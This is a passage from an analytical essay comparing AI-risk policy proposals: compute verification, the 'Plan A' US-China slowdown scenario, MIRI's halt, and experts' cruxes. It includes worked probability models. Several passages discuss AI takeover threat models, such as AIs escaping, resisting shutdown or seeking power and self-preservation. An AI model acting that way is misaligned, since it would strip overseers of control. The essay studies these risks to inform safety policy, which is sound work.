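Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires much less, so inspectors could look for training by monitoring the cables. They could also copy a random sample of the traffic and rerun the work on a trusted computer to see whether it matches what the company declared. If 1% of the declared work were really banned training, and each check could recognize it, 500 random checks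 would have a 99.3% chance of catching some of it (1 − 0.99^500). In practice the checks would be less reliable, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

No number of samples from declared data centers will reveal an undeclared one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of verification. A country can show inspectors what one building is doing, but it can't show them that it has no others, and several small sites could train a model together. Chips that report their location would help, although anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false one. The paper also lists the trade-off between transparency and security, since giving inspectors more access lets them steal more.

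### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and their colleagues published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. (Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to E are a separate scheme.) *AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains the main steps in his blog post *Introducing Plan A*.

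| When | What happens in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| 2028 | AI becomes the main issue in the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The president offers China a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips and stop new training runs |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in data centers that both sides monitor, under a limit on capability that they raise together |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at AIs about as good as the top human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment |
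| About 2040 | Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they hand over some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows |

Under the deal, chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch the factories. Companies move their existing chips to data centers that the other country can inspect. They must also publish their research methods, but not their finished models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices.

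Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander reports that developing it would take one to two years. Kokotajlo estimated that the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). This is much less than companies already spend on data centers, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

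The authors think investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build a military AI in secret, and they calculate that this project would need more than ten years to become decisive. A lot depends on that calculation, and a sympathetic reviewer, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, became more nervous about it because it relies on guesses about how much computing power a secret project needs. Published research could also help the secret project by supplying many of its methods.

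### Why China might agree

Plan A predicts that China will share some American fears, such as losing control of AI or seeing it disrupt society. It also argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for China. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the present course is terrible for China and that its leaders will realize this as AI improves and the US stays ahead.

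In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that rival states could agree to slow down. The US lead in AI was perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident, rising power might not believe that it needs one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid its downfall, even if it does. Kokotajlo replied that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the US would want one more if China caught up.

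This reply is reasonable, but it means the two countries may never both want a deal at the same time. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports one critic's view that China might accept equality with America but not a deal that locks in American superiority. He thinks that if the critic is right, there is probably no deal both would sign, though he adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them. Plan A does move toward equality, which will make it more attractive in Beijing but harder to sell in Washington. Under the plan, the US share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

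Some Americans also expect China to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US security think tank, argued in July that China habitually takes the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their costs. Plan A proposes a deal designed for two countries that each expect the other to cheat. But inspections can only detect cheating, and someone then has to respond to it.

1a3orn also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. Countries usually want to know how they will settle such disputes before they give each other power over their economies. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much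 structure to include, and that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present situation. He may be right, but the lack of rules could still stop either country from signing.

### The president that Plan A assumes

Chinese leaders in the scenario act as the authors think they really would, but American leaders make only good decisions. Alexander says openly that America is wise "by narrative fiat". The authors assumed this to show what a competent government could do, so the scenario isn't a forecast of how American institutions would behave.

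They make up for this by estimating the chance of anything like Plan A happening, which they put at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the deal happens. Without it, he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI. If "more likely than not" means 60%, a 5% chance of the deal gives an overall risk of 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60% = 58%, and a 20% chance gives 51%. Someone who accepted all of Kokotajlo's technical views but thought the deal 80% likely would put the overall risk at 24% and would count as a moderate.

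*A short summary of AI 2040* also predicts that the leading AI companies will fight the plan. The employees who asked for an international slowdown may still have been sincere, because a company could want everyone to slow down and still oppose a deal that makes it publish its most valuable methods.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A holds back software but lets the supply of chips keep growing, on the theory that it is safer to make AI more capable with extra computing power than with new designs that people understand less well. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the extra chips would make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs that do AI research rapidly improve themselves.

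His figures come from the plan's own assumptions. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore be about 25 (5²) times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, taking about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, it would be about 600 (5⁴) times faster, taking less than a day. Companies would also have a stock of published but banned algorithms that a cheater could start using at once.

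The figure of 600 is probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some experiments take a week however many chips you have. If a year of progress includes ten such experiments in sequence, it would take at least ten weeks unless the AIs find a way around the waits. But even a ten-week explosion would be much too fast for most governments.

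A better reply, from a review of *Plan A by AI 2040*, is that speed may not be the main source of the risk. What people know about alignment when the explosion starts also matters, and they would know more in 2040 than in 2030. In the condition T × u ≥ D, a late collapse makes T tiny, but ten years of research might already have done most of D. If those years solve nothing, however, T is shorter and D is unchanged.

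Davidson says his objection matters less to a pessimist. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10%, perhaps because a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion, building the chips could raise that risk a lot.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Plan A addresses this problem by having each country build its new data centers where the other could easily seize or destroy them, the US in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It resembles an earlier idea by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argued that countries could, without any agreement, deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage.

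Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's chips would work. The victim would have to detect the violation, be able to destroy the chips before the cheater had finished, and decide to do it. If the probabilities of these were, for illustration, 90%, 90% and 50%, multiplying them would give the threat only about a 40% chance of working. Better sensors would barely help, because even perfect detection would raise this only to 45%.

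Davidson worries most about the decision to respond to cheating. In a nuclear standoff, each side holds back because it knows the other would retaliate. Here, a country that caught its rival cheating would have to start the destruction, knowing that it would lose its own data centers in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the cheater from quickly rebuilding, and by the late 2030s those would make up most of the physical economy. The evidence might also be unclear. 1a3orn notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a government might learn of an AI violation from a panel of experts who disagree.

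Building data centers to be vulnerable might even cause a crisis. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such data centers invite a first strike, or a hasty strike after a false alarm. Davidson suggests removing human hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, but this seems an odd remedy when people aren't yet sure they can trust AI.

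Davidson's other suggestion is more convincing. Governments could ban new chip factories and let software improve slowly instead. If this went badly, they could build more chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and the new designs may be harder to monitor. Larsen has written that building more data centers is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and the monitoring and destruction are reliable. He and Davidson therefore agree on much of the logic. They disagree mainly about whether a government would carry out its threat, which is a forecast about institutions in the 2030s.

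### MIRI's longer halt

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more demanding agreement, in which a coalition led by the US and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. People would keep the AI they already had. Since nobody knows where the point of no return is, the agreement would stop all work that makes the most capable general AI more capable. MIRI says the halt might have to last for decades. It concedes that this would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

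Plan A's authors take a full halt seriously, and call their own version of it Plan S. They prefer Plan A because they don't expect a halt to last. Alexander's examples are the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The length of the agreement matters a great deal:

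| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |

If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a ten-year plan is a reasonable bet and a thirty-year halt will probably fail. But MIRI's halt might do less damage than the ten-year plan if it collapsed, because companies would not have spent the time building enormous numbers of chips.

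The two proposals also rest on different views of alignment. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers probably couldn't solve alignment on their own in a decade, but that a billion honest AIs as good as human experts might in a few years. Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but he doubts people would listen.

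Soares, the pessimist, therefore needs governments to do something harder than Plan A requires, which is to maintain a halt for decades with much less economic growth to keep voters happy. He thinks the problem is too hard for an easier agreement to solve, and he doesn't seem to trust governments more than Kokotajlo does. He gives the halt only "a shot", and sees some value in attempting Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

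### What governments are doing now

The US and China have begun to arrange talks on AI. Beijing announced a dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, though Washington had not issued a matching statement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries keep the talks modest, exchanging technical advice on problems such as cyberattacks and leaving out export controls and anything resembling arms control. Such talks would be easier to achieve than Plan A, but they wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

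A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

The rule is an attempt to slow down only China, so it is evidence against an agreement any time soon. It could still help one later, because the US government is showing that it can restrict who uses a chip as well as who buys it, and that it will accept some lost sales for security. Davidson had cited Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a preview of how companies would resist destroying chips. This rule is a small piece of evidence against that prediction.

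It may also give China a stronger reason to negotiate. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But China could respond by making more of its own chips, which would make TSMC's records less useful to inspectors. China is also not obviously losing yet. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the best publicly available American model, though American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

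A wider group of governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

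Plan A requires an agreement within about three years. The Geneva talks may be too pessimistic a comparison, because talks between two countries can move much faster than talks among many. The first US-Soviet negotiations to limit strategic nuclear weapons took two and a half years. But both countries already had many of the weapons they were limiting, and satellites could count the missile silos.

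The governments could save time by developing monitoring equipment before they agree on what to limit. The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. If the two countries wait for a crisis, they may need another one to two years before they can properly check each other's data centers, which might be too late if Christiano is right about how soon superintelligence could arrive.

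## What lists of cruxes say about institutions

Several people have tried to list what specialists in AI risk disagree about. The lists are largely about how AI works and how hard it is to align, and institutions mostly don't appear near the top. This suggests that institutions aren't the main source of the gap between pessimists and moderates, although there are good reasons not to treat the lists as rankings.

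### How many items are about institutions

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of 15 disputed hypotheses, such as whether the first human-level AI will act like a single agent with goals. Arrows connect each answer to the other hypotheses and safety approaches that it favors. *The Crux List* (Mowshowitz, 2023) contains hundreds of questions whose answers might change someone's risk estimate, and on which Mowshowitz was very uncertain or had met strong disagreement.

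In *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, Aryeh Englander (2024) asked other people to list their cruxes. A proposition counts as a crux if you give it at least a 5% chance of being true and at least a 5% chance of being false, and your risk estimate would shift by at least 5% depending on which it is. Englander offered six examples, and the replies added about 23 more.

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is a response to an essay in which Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. It contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

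In the table below, an item counts as institutional if settling it would mainly require predicting what companies, governments or the public will do. Items about how quickly or suddenly AI improves count as takeoff. Items about what AI systems will be like, or how hard they are to align, count as technical. The rest cover other questions, such as when human-level AI will arrive or what would count as a catastrophe.

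| List | Items | Takeoff | Technical | Institutions | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cottier and Shah | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Christiano, agreements | 19 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Christiano, disagreements | 27 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Mowshowitz, main headings | About 35 | 2 | About 15 | 4 | About 15 |
| Englander, examples | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Replies to Englander | About 23 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

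Someone else would sort a few of these differently. Cottier and Shah's "creeping failure" is the possibility that small AI problems pile up because there is always an incentive to ignore the next one. It is counted here as technical, but it is partly about how companies behave. Three of Christiano's agreements, counted as "other", are about which risks get attention from researchers and the public. A fourth, counted as technical, is that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. His first disagreement, also counted as technical, is partly institutional. If you move all of these to the institutional column, it holds 8 of his 19 agreements but only 3 of his 27 disagreements.

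Mowshowitz's questions nest several levels deep, so his totals are approximate. His four institutional headings cover warning shots, national regulation, global coordination, and what laboratories and governments would do once human-level AI was close. He also asks whether people would shut down an AI that had escaped, which depends on the AI's abilities and people's willingness to switch off the internet. Another heading mentions "civilizational capacity", but the questions under it concern how to reason about the future. He concluded that there are many disagreements that affect each other, and no compact central one.

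### Why a count doesn't measure importance

The zero for Cottier and Shah reflects their choice to cover ideas closely connected to AI systems working against people, rather than everything that affects the risk. A commenter pointed out that they had left out an important non-technical crux, whether AI researchers will be careful and competent by default.

The commenter's evidence was a summary of Shah's own opinions. Shah expected researchers to correct safety problems rather than hack around them and, like Sinick, thought people would be careful because they would be among the victims. The commenter thought many people at MIRI would disagree and would expect companies to patch problems superficially. One of the pair, replying for both, agreed that this was a real crux and would be good to add.

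The omission matters because Shah's optimism depended partly on this belief. In August 2019 he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who already worried about it. He gave the most weight to the argument that AI would develop gradually enough for people to correct it as they went, and that researchers would do so. The diagram has three boxes for the first part of that argument, which is a forecast about takeoff, but none for the second, which is a forecast about institutions.

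Counts also depend on what someone is responding to and how finely they divide the subject. Christiano was answering an essay mostly about technical obstacles, so one would expect most of his replies to be technical. Five of his disagreements rest at least partly on one belief, that AI will improve fairly smoothly. If he changed his mind about that, he would probably revise all five, so they are closer to one crux than to five. By contrast, the entire problem of getting rival countries to stop building powerful AI is a single item.

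Englander's test sets a minimum size for a crux but no maximum, so a crux that would move your estimate by 5 points and one that would move it by 50 each take up one line. Most respondents didn't say how far each of their cruxes would move them. One who addressed this was 75% confident that nobody had good plans for a period when very capable AI is widely available, and wrote that their risk estimate would drop "a lot" if international coordination turned out to be easy. The same respondent admitted to being quite ignorant of governance, which may be a common reason technical people write more about technical cruxes.

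A belief can also matter a lot to two people's estimates without explaining why the estimates differ. Suppose two people think the risk is 20 percentage points higher if governments fail to act. If one is 90% sure that governments will fail and the other thinks it 40% likely, their disagreement about governments accounts for 20 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 10 points of the gap between their estimates. If both are 90% sure, the belief accounts for none of the gap, although each could correctly list it as a crux.

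### Whether Shah thinks adequacy is the main crux

Asking people directly how much institutions matter to them is more informative, and someone did this in 2022. Yudkowsky and others, including Christiano, Shah and Cotra, had debated AI the previous autumn in long written chats, which MIRI published as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The series closed with an open discussion, where several of the debaters agreed to answer questions in March.

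One participant suggested that a major crux about AI strategy was whether civilization is generally adequate, meaning that it behaves sensibly. The reply almost certainly came from Shah, since its writer had left academia for DeepMind. He considered disagreements about how intelligence works far more important. Examples would be whether a very capable AI must pursue goals of its own, or whether what it learns in training will carry over to new situations.

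Shah seems to have acted on this opinion. When another participant asked for a concrete story in which things go well, he shared an old document about what AI systems would do and how organizations would behave. He said he hadn't brought it up earlier because the disagreement was much more about the "mechanisms underlying intelligence", which the document barely discussed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had read an early part of the debate, similarly thought the main crux was what kinds of minds are possible and what this implies about takeoff.

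Although Shah is a moderate, he called civilization "pretty pathetic" at doing good compared with what it could accomplish. He said that incentives were often crazy, that small groups with veto powers blocked good ideas, and that decision-makers often took actions they could have known were bad because the actions would look good to whoever was judging them. Most of this criticism resembles Yudkowsky's, but Shah added that the world still runs mostly smoothly and that most people behave reasonably given their constraints.

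His predictions about AI were more favorable. He was over 95% confident that even the biggest technology companies would realize AI might end the world and would have some process for handling this. This was a very low bar, since "any kind of process at all" would count. The questioner later asked whether the processes would be sufficient, which is much closer to what pessimists and moderates dispute now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have safety processes, and all three had serious lapses in 2026.

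Shah also expected government regulation to help, because he thought companies mainly trade speed against safety and even random rules were unlikely to make them faster. If he included a military race to build AI, he leaned toward thinking government involvement would do more harm than good, though he described this view as really unstable.

The questioner then asked Shah whether any related question felt more relevant to him. Shah answered that changing his mind on any of these institutional questions would shift his risk estimate by some amount. He thinks of the risk in terms of oversight, meaning whatever developers use to judge and correct an AI while they train it. In his view, oversight has to reach some unknown strength before the AI does what its overseers intended, and the risk depends mainly on whether the developers of powerful systems have oversight that strong. He thought this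 depended primarily on the quality of technical solutions, but certainly also on civilizational adequacy.

Institutions play a role in this model when a company has a strong enough method available but skips it to stay ahead of a competitor. The model doesn't include an estimate of how often this would happen. Shah's judgment that technical quality matters more is therefore a separate forecast, which someone could reject while accepting the rest of his view.

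He had just spent days arguing with Yudkowsky, so his answer is still good evidence about their disagreement. It is weaker evidence about other people's disagreements, since two moderates who agree about how intelligence works might differ mainly over institutions. People also don't always know which of their beliefs led to their conclusions, and it is natural for a technical researcher to think technical questions matter most.

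### What Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about

Christiano's list shows that a moderate can share much of a pessimist's low opinion of institutions. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until such systems exist, and that there may be no fire alarm. Even with a consensus, he thought there was "a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way". He considered it wishful thinking to answer a story of catastrophe by saying that people wouldn't let it happen. He also agreed that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating.

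The fourth institutional agreement concerns whether humanity rises to the challenge when a new problem has very high stakes. Christiano was 50–50 on this in 2019, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. Soares drew a similar lesson from the pandemic later the same year, so they at least agreed on the direction of the update.

In 2013, Christiano expected the profit motive to make developers fix badly controlled AI. By 2022, he thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He had become much more pessimistic about institutions without becoming pessimistic about the outcome.

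Most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky are about science. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments on weaker systems, and he expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks checking research is usually much easier than producing it, which would help people supervise AIs that do research. A later review of the list sorted the main disagreements under three headings, none of them about institutions: takeoff speed, attitudes to aligning AI with roughly current methods, and standards of argument.

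In his first disagreement, however, Christiano separates the scientific problem from the institutional one. He accepts that developers must align the first critically dangerous AI on the first try, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. Nothing forces them to do so before pressing ahead, which he thinks makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. So although he disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about science, he may well think that institutions are the bigger obstacle.

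Two of the disagreements are directly about politics. Both concern what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", the last step of MIRI's 2017 plan, in which a careful project uses its AI to stop other AI projects. The usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Christiano considers the idea misguided, because aligned AIs could lower the risk in many smaller ways. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow.

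Christiano also objects that many pivotal acts would give one company overwhelming power so that it could impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The company could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and existing governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. He can believe this and still doubt that governments would handle AI well, because a government can notice that a company is trying to overthrow it much more easily than it can judge whether the company's next model is aligned.

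Christiano preferred ordinary political persuasion. He conceded that getting governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gave it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving by any route. Suppose Christiano gave such a policy a 10% chance of being adopted and Yudkowsky gave humanity a 2% chance of surviving (both numbers are invented). If Yudkowsky agreed that the policy would save humanity, he could give its adoption at most a 2% chance, a fifth of Christiano's estimate. Otherwise, he must have thought that the policy would often fail to prevent the catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

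This also shows that the list of agreements can be misleading. "A good chance" of a useless response could mean 40% to Christiano and 99% to Yudkowsky, and both would still agree with the sentence. Their agreement that institutions will probably do badly doesn't establish that they agree about how badly.

The dispute over pivotal acts has become less important since 2022. MIRI now hopes for an international agreement to halt AI development, the sort of political remedy Christiano preferred. Yudkowsky says humanity should back off and find ways to make people smarter before it continues. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano now needs to believe that one company can save the world, though they may still disagree about how likely governments are to do it.

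Someone who combined Christiano's 2022 opinions about institutions with Yudkowsky's about alignment would almost certainly be a pessimist, because the technical problem would be close to hopeless and governments probably wouldn't stop people from attempting it. It is harder to say whether someone with Yudkowsky's opinions about institutions and Christiano's about alignment would be a pessimist. If alignment needs only a few years of serious work, much would depend on whether companies do any of it.

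### Interviews with safety researchers

Institutions come up more often when an interviewer asks what would prevent a catastrophe. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organization FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that AI safety work had saved the world from a catastrophe, and to describe that work. Eight talked about technical solutions and seven about regulation, though two others said they weren't enthusiastic about regulation. Three wanted to slow AI development down, and one was explicitly against it.

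When McLean asked how things might go wrong, four people emphasized recklessness or a lack of care at AI companies. David Krueger went further and called humanity's failure to solve global coordination problems "the fundamental underlying issue". He compared AI to climate change, where 40 or 50 years of scientific agreement had not produced effective coordinated action. Others were less certain, including Adam Gleave, who considered it an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

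These numbers are minimums. McLean didn't raise every topic with every person, so the ten people who didn't emphasize regulation weren't necessarily against it. He also chose the sample partly for its variety of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore can't show whether pessimists like Soares and Yudkowsky differ from moderates mainly over institutions.

The lists do show that it is hard to separate someone's political opinions from their technical ones. Ben Cottier, who co-wrote the 2019 diagram, told McLean that buying time was a useful goal because he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly. He wanted institutions to act because he thought the technical problem was hard. If he had decided alignment was easy, he might have lost interest in a slowdown without changing his mind about governments.

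### A survey about a different disagreement

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) covers a wider disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people in AI and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated nine statements, none of which is about how companies or governments would respond to danger. Field had used a language model to extract common objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into the statements. If the interviewees rarely talked about institutions, the survey would have missed that topic too.

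The statement closest to an institutional forecast is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field classes it as technical, and 35% of participants agreed with it. Participants could disagree because they thought the AI might prevent people from turning it off, or because they thought people might refuse to turn off an AI that was making them a lot of money. These two reasons can't be told apart in the data.

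Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, tend to think the catastrophic risks are overstated, and want human-level AI sooner. Others expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to seek things like power and self-preservation, were less likely to say the risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

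Soares and Christiano would both belong in the second cluster. They know the alignment literature well, and neither thinks of a superintelligence as a controllable tool, but they disagree about whether humanity will probably survive. Only about ten of Field's participants were safety researchers, too few to explain this kind of disagreement even if the survey had included questions about institutions. To explain it, researchers would need to ask each person to estimate the risk if companies and governments respond adequately, the risk if they don't, and the probability that they will.

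## How much of the gap the institutional forecast explains

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 99% and a moderate puts it at 32%. Even if both wrote down all their beliefs, there would be several answers to how many of the 67 points between them come from what they expect of companies and governments, as an invented example shows.

Both people accept that things go well if T × u ≥ D, that is, if companies and governments turn enough of the available time into safety work. Neither knows exactly how much work alignment needs, so each treats that amount, D, as lognormal: its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each therefore thinks D has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 4.5 of their median.

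| | Pessimist | Moderate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median D | 3 years | 0.5 years |
| T | 1 year | 2 years |
| u | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Work done, T × u | 0.1 years | 1 year |
| Median D ÷ work done | 30 | 0.5 |
| Risk | 99% | 32% |

The risk is the probability that D exceeds T × u:

Risk = Φ(ln(median D ÷ (T × u)) ÷ 1.5)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the pessimist, ln 30 ÷ 1.5 = 2.27, and Φ(2.27) is about 99%. For the moderate, ln 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = −0.46, and Φ(−0.46) is about 32%.

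If the pessimist adopts the moderate's opinion of institutions (a u of 0.5) and changes nothing else, the ratio falls from 30 to 6 and the risk falls about 10 points to 88%, closing about a sixth of the gap. If the moderate instead adopts the pessimist's u of 0.1, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the risk rises about 41 points to 73%, closing about three-fifths of the gap.

In both cases, the disagreement about institutions is over a factor of five in how much alignment work gets done. This hardly matters to the pessimist, who thinks alignment needs 30 times as much work as people will do, so five times as much would still be far too little. The moderate thinks people will probably do just enough, so losing four-fifths of the work would be a disaster.

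One way to avoid choosing a starting point is to compare the ratios. The pessimist's ratio is 60 times the moderate's, which is the product of a factor of 5 from u, 2 from T and 6 from D. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each belief gets a share of the total. Another way is to change the beliefs one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and average each belief's effect.

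| Belief | Factor | Share of the gap in logs | Average effect on the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response of institutions (u) | 5 | 39% | 26 points |
| Time available (T) | 2 | 17% | 11 points |
| Alignment difficulty (D) | 6 | 44% | 30 points |

The 39% applies only to this example, because it depends on made-up numbers. But the example shows how, when two people disagree sharply about institutions, one can truthfully say that the subject barely affects their estimate and the other that it affects theirs more than anything else.

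### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will, meaning how much cost and delay those in power will accept. It covers five plans, although the title names four.

| Plan | Who acts | What this provides |
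| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years to spend on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months to spend on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to increase political will |

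Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He made both estimates with the same beliefs about how AI works, so the 68-point difference comes from what people do. The odds of takeover are about 40 times as high under Plan E.

Someone's overall estimate is then an average of the risks, weighted by how likely they think each plan is. If Plans A and E were the only possibilities, a person who thought Plan A 80% likely and Plan E 20% likely would put the risk at 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 75% = 21%. With the likelihoods reversed, the risk would be 61%. So two people could accept all of Greenblatt's technical views, and one could still be a moderate and the other a pessimist. Real forecasters would differ less, because they would give a lot of weight to the plans in the middle. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, which depend on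 the staff and leaders of AI companies.

The likelihoods can also change without any technical discovery. According to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), until about 2023 people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely. After ChatGPT alerted the public, they decided it was more likely than they had expected. On Greenblatt's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 7 points.

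But Greenblatt's risk estimates are lower than a pessimist's would be. Soares doubts that the AI Futures Project's ten-year plan would work, so he would presumably put the risk under Greenblatt's Plan A far above 7%. Suppose a pessimist's estimates ran from 70% under Plan A to 99% under Plan E. Raising the probability that Plan A happens from 20% to 80% would lower the pessimist's overall risk estimate by only 17 points, compared with 41 points on Greenblatt's figures.

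The plans also combine having time with using it well, which u and T treat separately. Plan C requires the leading company both to have a lead and to be willing to spend it on safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month to spend on safety. If so, Anthropic could have all the political will that Plan C requires and still get less than half of the minimum time.

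Greenblatt's estimates deserve some respect because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI in 2025. That ranking is good evidence that Greenblatt understands how fast AI is improving, but it isn't much evidence about whether anyone can estimate the risk of takeover after a ten-year international agreement.

### Carlsmith's six premises

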